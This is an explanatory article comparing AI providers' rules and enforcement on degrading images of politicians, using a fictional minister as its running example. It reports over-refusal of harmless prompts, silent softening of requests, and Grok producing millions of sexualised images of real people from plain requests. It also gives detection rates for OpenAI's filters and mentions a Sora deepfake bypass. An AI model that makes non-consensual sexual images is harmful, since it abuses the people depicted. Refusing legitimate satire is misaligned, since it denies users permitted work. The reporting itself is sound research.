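# Policies for generating degrading imagery of real political figures

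## What counts as degrading imagery, and who can refuse to make it

Degrading imagery of a political figure is any picture that makes people think less of a real politician by ridiculing, humiliating, sexualising or dehumanising them. A picture can be degrading without being wrong. The definition covers a newspaper cartoon that makes a corrupt minister lose an election as well as a faked nude. For most of history, making such a picture took someone who could draw, paint or retouch. Now an image generator can make one from a written request (a prompt). AI providers, the companies that offer these programs, therefore have to decide very quickly which pictures of politicians their systems will make. Users of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, were making 4 billion images a week by November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

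### Four requests about one minister

Suppose that Clara Venn, a fictional energy minister, has approved a gas pipeline after taking campaign donations from the firms that will build it. She declared the donations, and nobody has evidence of anything worse. Four people ask an image generator for pictures of her. The first wants a cartoon of Venn as a puppet, with her donors holding the strings. The second wants a photorealistic image of her accepting an envelope of cash from a pipeline executive in a restaurant. The third uploads her official portrait and asks for a nude. The fourth wants Venn shown as a rat, swarming out of a drain with other rats.

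All four pictures would degrade her. The puppet makes her look weak and bought, and the envelope makes her look like a criminal. The nude exposes her to strangers, some of whom will think less of her even though she did nothing. The rat invites the disgust people feel for pests, which they exterminate. So anyone sorting these requests can't rely on the word "degrading" and needs more specific questions. Is the image sexual? Does it assert something false? Does it look like a record of a real event? Does it attack her conduct, her body, a group she belongs to, or her safety?

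Of these four requests, only the nude is sexual. That distinction is less decisive than it seems, because a cartoonist could draw Venn in bed with the pipeline executive to make the same point as the puppet cartoon.

It is harder to decide whether an image is false. The restaurant picture amounts to a factual claim that Venn took cash from this man. Nobody thinks the puppet's strings are real, but readers will take the cartoon to mean that donors steer her decisions, which is part public record (the donations) and part opinion. The rat contains almost nothing to fact-check. The nude amounts to a claim that Venn once posed for a camera if it is shared as a leaked photograph, but not if it is labeled "AI fake", though it humiliates her either way.

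A picture can be false without looking like a record of a real event. A pen-and-ink drawing of Venn and the envelope makes the same accusation as the photorealistic version, but it doesn't look like proof. OpenAI built a safeguard on this difference before the 2026 US midterm elections. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, reported that the company would "cartoonify" images that contained election interference or aimed to discourage voting, so that viewers would be less likely to mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence. The change of style affects only one of the four answers, and a cartoon of Venn pocketing the cash still accuses her of a crime.

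The photorealistic version is usually called a "deepfake", which is a realistic image, video or recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. A sexual deepfake shows a real person nude or in a sexual situation without their consent.

The puppet and envelope pictures both attack Venn's conduct, the first by commenting on what she did and the second by inventing something she did not do. The nude attacks her body and has nothing to do with the pipeline. What the rat picture attacks depends on details missing from the request. If the other rats wear the dress of a religious minority to which Venn belongs, the picture attacks the minority through her. If an exterminator stands over her with a gun outside a house that viewers can recognise as hers, the picture raises a concern about her safety. If the rats are gnawing at a heap of pipeline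 money, the picture is closer to an attack on her conduct and to satire, which is ridicule that makes a critical point about its target's conduct, views or power.

### Who can stop an image, and what they can see

Only the provider can refuse before the picture exists, but it has very little information to base that decision on. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists what the company's software examines: the written prompt, any image the user has uploaded, the two together (to catch "malicious edits"), and the finished picture before the user sees it. The list doesn't include the picture's caption or audience, because neither exists yet. The person who asks for the puppet may be a professional cartoonist, a rival's campaign worker or a bored teenager, and all three could type the same prompt. Users sometimes explain what a picture is for, but the provider can seldom check the explanation,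 and it can't tell from the prompt whether Venn really took the envelope.

Some images are made without going through a provider's checks. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it outside its maker's filters. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of European parliamentarians, Shultz (2026) notes that people who make such images often use tools they have downloaded to their own machines.

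A platform such as Instagram or X acts after someone has posted the picture, so it has the caption, the account and the first reactions, which can change what viewers take the picture to be. In January 2026 the White House defended altered images on its social media accounts as memes and promised more of them. Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026) reported a comment by David Rand of Cornell University that calling an altered image a meme looks like an attempt to pass it off as a joke. A platform can read that label and weigh it against the picture, but a provider that receives only a request for the same alteration cannot. However, the platform does not normally see the prompt, and may not even know that AI was involved unless the file still carries provenance data, the metadata or invisible watermark that records how an image was made. Other users may also have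 copied the picture before any moderator looks at it.

The same company can be both provider and platform. The Columbia Journalism Review article *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) discusses the TikTok-style video apps that OpenAI and Meta launched in 2025. A company that runs such an app can refuse to make a clip, and it can also take the clip down later, when it has information it lacked at first.

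Courts act last. A judge can hear from the person pictured and the people who spread the image, demand evidence of what is true, and ask what harm followed, but a court can order removal before all of that is done. In September 2026, the Delhi High Court directed Meta to remove images after a woman complained that someone had digitally altered her photographs and circulated them, and it issued notices to leaders of the Cockroach Janta Party (Outlook India, *Delhi HC Orders Takedown Of 'AI-Morphed' Images, Issues Notices To CJP Leaders*, 2026). Outlook India still called the alteration "alleged", so the order rested on a claim the court had yet to test.

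Even a quick takedown order comes after the harm. Shultz makes this complaint about several laws, including the French and Australian deepfake statutes of 2024 and the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. Under each of them, someone reports the image, someone removes it, and a prosecution sometimes follows. By then, somebody has found the image and it has usually circulated. Italy made spreading deepfakes a crime in October 2025, but the authorities there act only when the victim complains, so they do nothing if the victim never learns of the image. They also pursue the person who spread the image rather than the maker of the tool.

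### Drawing from a name and editing a photograph

A request that contains only the words "Clara Venn" works if the generator has already learned her face from its training data, a vast collection of captioned pictures. Her name has to appear with her face often enough for the model to connect the two. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how often is enough in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* They used three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight generator, to make 1,000 pictures of each of 400 politicians. They then estimated how many training pictures showed each politician, and looked for the count at which the generated faces began to resemble the real ones. That count was about 234 in two of the versions and 369 in the third. People with few training pictures scored close to zero for likeness. The corresponding counts for film stars and other celebrities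 were higher, at 364 and 527, perhaps because politicians more often appear alone in the frame.

Those models are old now, and their thresholds may not carry over to current ones, but a generator still needs to have seen a face, in training or elsewhere, to reproduce it. In 2025, researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked six generators for pictures of public figures at a protest. Grok and Meta AI both tried to draw Zohran Mamdani, then running for mayor of New York, and got him wrong, CJR reported. OpenAI's Images 2.0 had a training cutoff of December 2025, and it cannot accurately render people who emerged later without a live web search, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI says the model's "thinking mode" can run such searches. If Venn took office last month, a generator without web access may well produce someone who doesn't look like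 Venn.

An uploaded photograph removes the difficulty. Shultz observes that one official portrait is enough raw material, and publishing one is a routine part of holding office. The tools are also becoming more faithful to what users give them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertised a model that better preserves the people and objects in reference photos and follows editing instructions more reliably over several rounds.

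Editing therefore also affects people who could not be drawn from their names alone, such as a town councillor or the minister's daughter. It also leaves the provider less sure who is pictured. Company rules and the law commonly treat a public figure, someone whose office or fame exposes them to more criticism, differently from a private person, and an unnamed photograph could show either. A picture drawn from a name is entirely invented, but an edited photograph keeps the real face and perhaps the real room and companions, so a viewer who recognises the occasion has some reason to believe the rest. Nudification, the use of AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or near-nude one, depends on this mixture of true and false. So does a good deal of harmless political humour, such as an image that puts Venn's photographed head on a puppet's body.

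### Two ways for a policy to fail

A policy on degrading imagery can fail by blocking political ridicule that people have every right to make, or by allowing abuse. Declining a request that the provider's own rules allow is called over-refusal, but this definition leaves out refusals caused by rules that are too strict. A company that bans all pictures of serving politicians and enforces the ban perfectly has an over-refusal rate of zero, even though its users can't make a cartoon of a politician as a puppet.

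Image generators that handle harmful prompts more safely also tend to refuse more harmless ones. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested leading generators on 1,800 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous and 1,785 harmful ones. They found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety on the harmful prompts and refusal of the harmless ones, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. One harmless prompt asked for an illustrated tutorial on blowing up buildings with fireworks in the video game *Minecraft*. Two of the four models shown refused it, and Cheng and colleagues attribute such refusals partly to reliance on sensitive keywords. The test dates from early 2025 and none of its nine categories was political satire, so it doesn't measure how often a current system would refuse to make the puppet. The trade-off may be partly the result of the company's own choices,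 since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused 88 per cent of the harmless prompts about individuals' privacy through ChatGPT but 7.5 per cent through the interface for developers.

More recent evidence concerns the opposite failure. In October 2026 Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated disinformation tests that they had run on six image generators in the spring, and found real safety improvements at only one company. The same month, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator had produced images with false claims about midterm candidates in 80 per cent of its tests. Like the restaurant picture, these images are made to mislead voters, so a low refusal rate for them is weak evidence of how the same systems would handle requests for the nude or the rats.

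Of the two errors, wrongly allowing an image is easier to notice than wrongly refusing one. Venn may hear about the nude from a journalist, and the company will hear about it from her lawyers. A citizen who was refused the puppet cartoon will probably give up without complaining. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, made this point in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that people who set rules rarely consider the value of what nobody got to make, and that broad restrictions always feel safest. She quoted a colleague's remark, meant as a warning, that "the safest model is the one that refuses everything". She also conceded that with public figures it is hard to separate news, satire and the interests of the person depicted. OpenAI's answer at the time was an opt-out list, open to anyone its models could depict. Such a list blocks images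 of a person regardless of what the user asks for, so if Venn signed up, she would block the puppet cartoon as well as the image with the envelope of cash.

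## What the AI providers' written rules say

A provider can write a rule about pictures of real people in four ways. It can refuse to depict public figures, or depict people only with their consent. It can depict everyone except those who object, as OpenAI's opt-out list did. Or it can let users choose any subject and ban particular harms, such as sexual images and defamation. OpenAI has tried all four, often several at once. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rely on lists of banned harms.

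### How OpenAI lifted its ban on public figures

OpenAI's older DALL·E generators had the simplest of these rules. The company used technical blocks meant to stop them from making any picture of a public figure, so nobody had to distinguish satire of a politician from abuse.

That changed on 25 March 2025, when OpenAI launched an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) announced that OpenAI would no longer block pictures of adult public figures. It would still try to block violent, hateful and erotic material that broke its policies, and photorealistic images of public figures who are children. OpenAI called this approach "more fine-grained" and hoped it would help "educational, historical, satirical and political speech". Public figures who objected could opt out. OpenAI also added a refusal to imitate the style of living artists, which indirectly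 affects political humour. A user could request a picture of Clara Venn as a puppet, but not one in the style of a working cartoonist.

Joanne Jang explained the reasoning that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She argued that employees of an AI lab "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, mainly because users always came up with things after a launch that the staff had never imagined, or that seemed obvious only in hindsight. She also thought that staff tended to weigh the two sides unfairly. They often asked whether anyone needed better tools for making memes when the same memes could hurt people. Jang considered this question flawed because it required small everyday pleasures to be justified against hypothetical worst cases.

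Jang's argument changed how the model handled requests to alter faces and bodies. The earlier model had refused requests such as "make this person heavier", and Jang objected that the refusal implied being heavy was offensive. Caricature consists largely of such edits. She also opposed a complete ban on swastikas, because they appear in educational and cultural settings too, and wrote that OpenAI was working on better ways to recognise harmful uses. A cartoonist who draws a politician in a swastika armband to accuse him of fascism also needs the symbol to be allowed in some contexts.

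The opt-out list came from the same reluctance to judge. Jang wanted the same rules for everyone, whatever their status. A special rule for public figures requires someone to decide who counts as one, which is easy for a president and hard for a town councillor who was once in the news. Jang did not want OpenAI to decide who was "important enough", so anyone the model could depict would be able to opt out. OpenAI's formal documents were narrower. Both the addendum and OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), a guidance page from July, offered the opt-out to "public figures", so the councillor's status would still matter.

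The list also lets the person with the strongest interest in blocking criticism decide. OpenAI's ban on erotic material already covered the nude of Venn, so if the other filters work, signing up mainly blocks pictures that the other rules allow. The best argument for the list is that filters sometimes fail, and blocking every picture of Venn would also stop a nude that the filters missed.

An opt-out protects only people who know about it, and OpenAI's rule treated politicians who had never heard of the form the same as those who didn't mind being depicted. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison wondered in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* whether there would be a "stampede" of public figures wanting to opt out. About two weeks later, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described a flood of images of public figures and remarked that politicians seemed either to have decided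 against opting out or not to know that they could. That impression was based on the images in circulation, which can't show which explanation applies to a given politician.

### Consent comes back

In its July 2025 guidance, OpenAI told users that they could not edit an image of any real person without that person's explicit consent. A user could ask by name for a drawing of Venn as a puppet, but could not put her photographed head on a puppet's body unless she agreed. OpenAI gave no reason for this difference in the guidance, but one good reason is that users can also edit pictures of private people. The guidance also barred images made to "impersonate, harass, intimidate, or otherwise harm the depicted individual". Read literally, "otherwise harm" would include a fair cartoon that led to a minister losing her job.

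Sora, OpenAI's video app, moved further towards consent after complaints in October 2025. OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made videos of him that it called "disrespectful" and his estate objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos (2)* (2025). The company acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures", but concluded that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over the use of their likeness. Three days later, it issued a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent organisations. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that Sora would no longer let users make videos with celebrities' likenesses or voices. OpenAI still listed consent and likeness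 protection among the app's safeguards in March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*.

Cranston had complained that people were using his likeness without his consent or any payment. That complaint makes sense for an actor, who earns a living from his face and can license it. A minister like Venn doesn't license hers, and voters have reasons to ridicule her that have nothing to do with entertainment. If OpenAI applied its October 2025 principle to every image of a politician, each cartoon of Venn would need her approval.

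OpenAI's general rules do not go that far. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The ban applies only if the person has not consented and the image could be mistaken for real. The puppet cartoon meets only the first condition, because nobody will take it for a photograph. The photorealistic picture of Venn accepting an envelope of cash meets both. A photorealistic Venn riding a pipeline like a rodeo bull probably meets only the first, although the clause specifically mentions photorealistic images.

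This clause is more than a year old. It was already in OpenAI's *Usage policies* of October 2025. According to OpenAI's changelog, the latest revision deals mainly with other matters, such as child protection and the use of OpenAI's models to train competing ones.

The current policy also bans harassment, defamation, impersonation and non-consensual intimate content. It has no exception for satire or art and doesn't mention public figures or the opt-out list. OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners, but its example is national security and law enforcement work, not satire.

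In *Feature Request*, a forum user posting as tong-118 asked OpenAI to make an exception for traditional fine art of public figures, arguing that it is less likely to deceive than photorealistic images. A reply promised only to log the idea for consideration. As written, the clause about authenticity already allows much of what the user wanted, since few people would mistake an oil painting for a photograph.

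OpenAI also bans political campaigning and lobbying. This rule depends on the user's purpose rather than the picture, so a rival's campaign worker would break it by asking for the puppet cartoon, but a professional cartoonist would not.

OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, make the policy seem rather stricter. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI warned that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including "political, sexual, or otherwise sensitive imagery of real people", and added that such images violate its usage policies. It repeated the warning in September in the card for Images 2.5. A footnote to that card's test results lists things the system should protect against, including "religious satire" and "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people".

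The usage policies do not ban religious satire. The footnote doesn't define the phrase, which may be shorthand for the hateful mockery of believers that OpenAI does forbid. OpenAI gave satire as one of its reasons for loosening its rules in March 2025, and included a form of satire in its list of hazards eighteen months later.

### What OpenAI tells the model

The usage policies are written for users, but OpenAI also publishes instructions for its models, called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". A user can switch off some of the Spec's rules by asking.

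The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody in a conversation can override a "root" rule. Only OpenAI can change a "system" rule, while developers and users can override rules at the lower levels. The ban on hateful content about protected groups, including anything that dehumanises them, is a root rule. The rule against erotica and extreme gore is a system rule that covers images as well as text, with an exception for scientific, historical, news, artistic and other suitable contexts. The rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals is only a user-level default, so the model should drop it when a user explicitly asks for abuse and no other rule forbids it.

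The rule on abuse would therefore allow a cruel puppet cartoon of Venn. It would also allow a picture of Venn as a rat, but the root rule would apply if the other rats wore the dress of a religious minority. In OpenAI's own, gentler example of permitted abuse, a short, balding professor asks the model to "roast" him, and the model should comply. Because he asks to be mocked himself, the example doesn't show how far OpenAI would let a user go in mocking someone else, although the rule's wording covers both cases.

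The rules on sexual satire are less clear. In a passage about possibly allowing erotica for adults, OpenAI promised a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. That covers the nude of Venn, but it doesn't clearly cover an ink drawing of her in bed with the pipeline executive, because the drawing isn't realistic and the erotica rule has an exception for art. The usage policies' ban on "non-consensual intimate content" might still cover the drawing, since it doesn't require realism.

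The Spec lets the model write political material for a broad audience, whichever politician it concerns. A root rule prohibits tailoring political content to manipulate a particular person or demographic group. The Spec therefore allows a cartoon of Venn meant for everyone, but not one designed to play on the fears of elderly voters in her district.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise a December 2025 update, mostly about teenagers, and an August 2026 update on teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises in users' questions, and the model's honesty about its own limits. Neither summary includes a change to the rules on sexual deepfakes, abuse or likeness, though both mention small edits without describing them.

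### Would satire break xAI's rules?

xAI started with a much shorter policy. In the version that took effect on 2 January 2025, xAI (2025) told people that they were free to use its service "as you see fit", provided that they behaved as good humans, obeyed the law, harmed nobody and respected its safeguards. It banned pornographic depictions of people and violations of their privacy or right to publicity, which is roughly a person's right to control the commercial use of their name and face. "Defaming" appeared in a list with scamming and spamming. xAI presented all of these as examples of illegal activity.

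The policy now appears under the name SpaceXSI and no longer includes the words "as you see fit". The version effective from 14 August 2026 bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering their likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context (SpaceXSI, 2026). It also bans deceptive impersonation and removing watermarks or provenance data. Another new clause bars users from depicting a person "in a defamatory manner" or "in a false light".

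Whether the puppet cartoon of Venn breaks that clause depends on whether the clause uses its terms in their legal or everyday sense. In law, defamation and false light have conditions and defences that protect much political satire. In everyday English, a picture is defamatory if it damages someone's good name, and it shows them in a false light if it gives a misleading impression of them. The cartoon is meant to damage Venn's reputation, and she would call it misleading, insisting that she approved the pipeline on its merits.

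The position of the clause favours the legal meaning. SpaceXSI placed it in a list of ways to violate a person's privacy or right to publicity, and American lawyers treat false light as a kind of privacy claim, so whoever wrote the clause was probably borrowing from the law. But SpaceXSI also widened the heading above it. In 2025 defamation was an example of "illegal activities", and the heading now reads "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities". Neither the new heading nor the clause itself requires an image to be unlawful.

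The word "defaming" still appears by itself elsewhere in the policy, but this is weak evidence that the longer phrase means something more, because the policy also repeats other bans. It twice bans critically harming human life and twice bans taking unauthorised actions on behalf of others.

SpaceXSI therefore probably didn't intend to ban ordinary political satire, but the literal wording of its policy does. The policy has no exception for satire, for public figures, or for drawings that nobody could mistake for a photograph. SpaceXSI can suspend or close the account of anyone who breaks the policy, including a user who wrongly assumed an image was allowed.

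The clause applies more clearly to the picture of Venn with the envelope of cash, which falsely presents her as guilty of a crime and so breaks the rule on either reading. The rats are harder to classify. They convey almost no factual claim about Venn, so the legal meaning hardly applies, and SpaceXSI has no specific rule against hateful or dehumanising images. If the rats wear religious dress, only general words such as "abusive" could cover them.

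### Anthropic's rule against humiliation

Anthropic has the broadest ban on non-sexual degradation of people. Its *Usage Policy*, which carries no effective date, applies to all the company's products rather than to images in particular, so it would cover, for instance, a picture that Claude draws by writing code. Users may not "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals", and there is no exception for people in power. Political satire is often meant to shame its target, so the puppet cartoon would break this rule if it were read literally.

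Another Anthropic clause forbids content that shames or critiques people's bodies for their size or shape. A caricature that exaggerates a minister's stomach comes close to that. Jang took nearly the opposite view when she defended edits that make a person heavier, though the two positions could be reconciled. She objected to the assumption that such an edit is always an insult, while the clause concerns content that promotes "harmful idealization" of bodies.

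Anthropic does mention satire in its rule against impersonating real people to mislead an audience, which "does not prohibit clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". That would protect a clearly labelled spoof speech by Venn. However, the exception applies only to that rule, and an exception in one rule usually implies that the others have none. On that reading, a labelled cartoon that humiliates Venn has no express protection. A more generous reading would allow the puppet cartoon, because the heading above the ban on humiliation concerns "cruel, abusive, or psychologically harmful conduct" and Anthropic's stated aim is to prevent real-world harm. The cartoon criticises how a minister used her office, and few people would call that bullying. This seems the more sensible reading, but users have to infer it.

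Anthropic also bans conspiratorial narratives that target an individual, and puppet strings are a stock image in conspiracy theories. The donations to Venn are on the public record, which is a reason to treat the cartoon of her as political commentary. If the user had invented the donors, the same drawing would be much closer to what Anthropic forbids.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the three companies' current usage policies and includes one entry from OpenAI's Model Spec. "Silent" means the policy has no specific rule, although a general ban on deception or abuse may still apply. The table does not cover the rules of Google, Meta, Midjourney and Adobe, which also offer image generators.

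| Provider and date | Sexual images of real people | Non-sexual humiliation | False or defamatory depictions | Photorealistic politicians | Campaign use | Exception for satire or art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Bans non-consensual intimate content | Bans harassment and intimidation; silent on humiliation as such | Bans defamation, deceit and impersonation | Bans use of a likeness without consent if it could confuse authenticity | Bans campaigning, lobbying and election interference | Silent; the October 2025 Model Spec exempts artistic contexts from its rule on erotica and gore |
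| SpaceXSI, 14 August 2026 | Bans nudification, pornographic depictions and sexual alterations of a likeness | Silent | Bans defamatory depictions and portrayal in a false light | Silent on realism; bans deceptive impersonation | Silent | Silent |
| Anthropic, undated | Bans non-consensual intimate imagery and all sexually explicit content | Bans shaming, humiliating and bullying individuals | Bans deceptive or misleading information about a person | Silent on realism; bans undisclosed synthetic media that falsely appear to come from a candidate or official | Silent on campaigning as such; bans false claims about candidates and hidden sponsorship | Clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction, under the impersonation rule only |

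The companies agree most closely about sexual images. None of them makes an exception for politicians, and a label such as "AI fake" wouldn't make the nude of Venn acceptable under any of the policies. They differ on images that are sexual but not explicit. SpaceXSI's phrase "intimate or sexual context" could well include the drawing of Venn in bed with the executive, even if a blanket fully covered both of them. Anthropic's ban on explicit content would not apply to that drawing, although its rule against humiliation might.

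The providers' rules on campaign use differ. OpenAI forbids the puppet cartoon if a rival party asks for it. SpaceXSI has no rule on the subject. Anthropic allows campaign material in principle, but the party may not lie about Venn or hide who paid for the cartoon.

The three companies give similar reasons for banning specific harms rather than depictions of real people. OpenAI and SpaceXSI write that they want to maximise users' control over the service while keeping its use responsible. Anthropic describes its policy as a balance between enabling beneficial uses and reducing harm. This approach helps satire because a provider doesn't need to keep a register of politicians or ask Venn for permission, and a citizen can mock her without being a professional artist.

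The policies depend largely on the words "harassment", "defamatory" and "humiliate", which they don't define. Somebody at the company has to decide what these words mean for a cartoon of a minister, and so becomes the kind of arbiter Jang wanted to avoid. The company then has to turn that decision into instructions for a model or a filter, and at that stage the rule applied in practice can differ from the written one. OpenAI admits that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken its policy.

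## What image generators make and refuse in practice

AI providers enforce their rules mostly with other AI models, which read the user's request and examine the pictures. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes how the company's checks run in sequence.

### Three checks on one request

Suppose someone uploads Clara Venn's official portrait and asks for a nude. A language model first checks the written request against OpenAI's policy, and it can refuse before anything reaches the image generator. If the request passes, a second model, which interprets both pictures and text, checks everything the user supplied. OpenAI also analyses the picture and the prompt together, because each can seem harmless alone. A request for beachwear is harmless when the photograph shows a shop mannequin, but it may not be when the photograph is Venn's portrait. The second model then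 checks the finished image, and the user sees it only if it passes.

The last check matters because a prompt doesn't always reveal what the generator will draw. OpenAI's April 2026 card for Images 2.0 reports how much each check caught. In the ordinary mode, 3,112 prompts designed to provoke violations led to 685 images that broke the rules. The check on the prompt flagged 77 per cent of those images, the check on the image flagged 87 per cent, and together they caught 96 per cent. In the slower "thinking mode", the generator broke the rules in 6.7 per cent of attempts instead of 22 per cent, but the checks missed 12.5 per cent of those violations, compared with 4 per cent in the ordinary mode. OpenAI had trained the thinking mode to turn a harmful request into a safe picture, so the remaining violations may have come from less obvious prompts.

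That kind of substitution could affect satire too. A user who asks for a savage cartoon of Venn may receive a mild one, which would not be counted as a refusal.

OpenAI again tested Images 2.5 with prompts it had designed to produce violations. Each prompt resulted in a safe picture, a block, or a violating picture that the user would have seen. The table shows the results for Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models, in the categories closest to degrading imagery.

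| Category | Safe picture | Violation blocked | Violation shown | Violation shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

OpenAI found no statistically significant differences between Sunburst and Images 2.0 in the rate of violating images let through, although Sunburst seems to have let through far fewer sexual and political ones. The percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with a test of 193 prompts in which Sunburst let through one violating image and Images 2.0 let through four. With so few failures, chance could easily explain the gap.

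OpenAI's number for political content also depends on what the company counts as a violation. NewsGuard found a far higher failure rate in October, but the two results don't conflict, because NewsGuard chose its own prompts and counted false claims, while OpenAI counted breaches of its own policy. A voter who sees a fake picture of a candidate will care more about whether it is false than whether it breaches that policy.

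The "other" category is the hardest to interpret because it combines religious satire and compromising depictions of real people with several unrelated problems, including attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI gives one rate for the whole category, so a failure could be a mocking drawing of a religious figure or a fake photograph of Venn taking a bribe. OpenAI does not report how often the system wrongly refused satire. The test included only prompts that OpenAI wanted to block, so a system that also blocked every harmless cartoon of Venn would have scored no worse.

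### Fifteen public figures at a protest

The Tow Center's protest test of October 2025 covered fifteen politicians, technology executives and other well-known people. CJR reported that, of the six generators tested, Grok refused none of the fifteen and Meta AI refused only the singer Taylor Swift. ChatGPT's generator depicted about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. Google had just loosened its rules, and its Gemini chatbot made realistic images of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo.

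Sora was the strictest, allowing depictions only of people who had opted in by creating a "cameo" of themselves, although the detection company Reality Defender made deepfakes with it within a day of its release. OpenAI said it treated Sora differently from ChatGPT because very realistic video and sound carry an extra risk of deception.

The test measured whether a company would let users depict a real person at all. Standing at a protest isn't degrading, so the fact that Grok put Harris in a crowd doesn't show whether it would have drawn her as a puppet or a rat. The results are also more than a year old, and OpenAI has replaced its image generator several times since.

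Nobody appears to have published results from requesting the same mocking or sexual picture of politicians from rival parties. ChatGPT drew both Vance and Harris, but fifteen people in one scene are far too few to show whether a generator treats Republicans and Democrats alike. Most of the evidence on sexual images comes from what users made with Grok.

### How Grok came to undress people

Grok has an account on X, a social network that belongs to the same company. Anyone could mention that account under another person's post and ask for a picture, which then appeared publicly. In December 2025 the company added an editing feature that let users alter a photograph someone else had posted by typing a few words such as "put her in a bikini", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The woman who had posted the photograph could then receive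 a notification of each new version. *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) describes each notification as a new instance of harassment.

Requests rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reported that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

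The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, produced a higher estimate. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It judged 12,995 of them to be sexualised and scaled this up to about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH included men and children as well as women, and counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It estimated a total of 23,000 images of children from the 101 in the sample.

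AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined a slightly earlier period in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). The group collected 20,000 images that Grok had made between 25 December and 1 January, had Google's Gemini describe them, and checked 100 by hand. In 53 per cent of the images, someone was wearing very little, such as underwear or a bikini. About four-fifths of those people appeared to be women.

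Each of these studies found that a very large share of Grok's output was sexualised, but they don't establish how many images were sexual deepfakes. A bikini picture may show an invented person, or someone who asked for a picture of themselves, as Musk did. AFP noted that CCDH had not said how many images were made without the consent of the people pictured.

None of the studies counted sexualised images of politicians. CCDH recognised some politicians in such images, including Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. Bouchaud found public figures in 6 per cent of the images and estimated that about a third of those figures were political, but this covers all images, whether or not the people in them were clothed. Most of the people Grok's users undressed were probably private individuals or minor online celebrities.

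X's rules already banned sexual objectification of people without their consent, and its bans on intimate images covered computer-generated ones, DiResta and Szóka note. xAI's own policy was less clear because it banned "pornographic" depictions of people, which probably did not include pictures of them in bikinis. Neither company's rules made much difference because the filters did not enforce them. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that users had not needed to get round any safeguards because Grok complied with plainly worded requests.

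xAI then restricted Grok in stages. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reported. A spokesperson for the British prime minister complained that this turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". On 14 January xAI announced that it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from editing images of real people into revealing clothing through Grok's account, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

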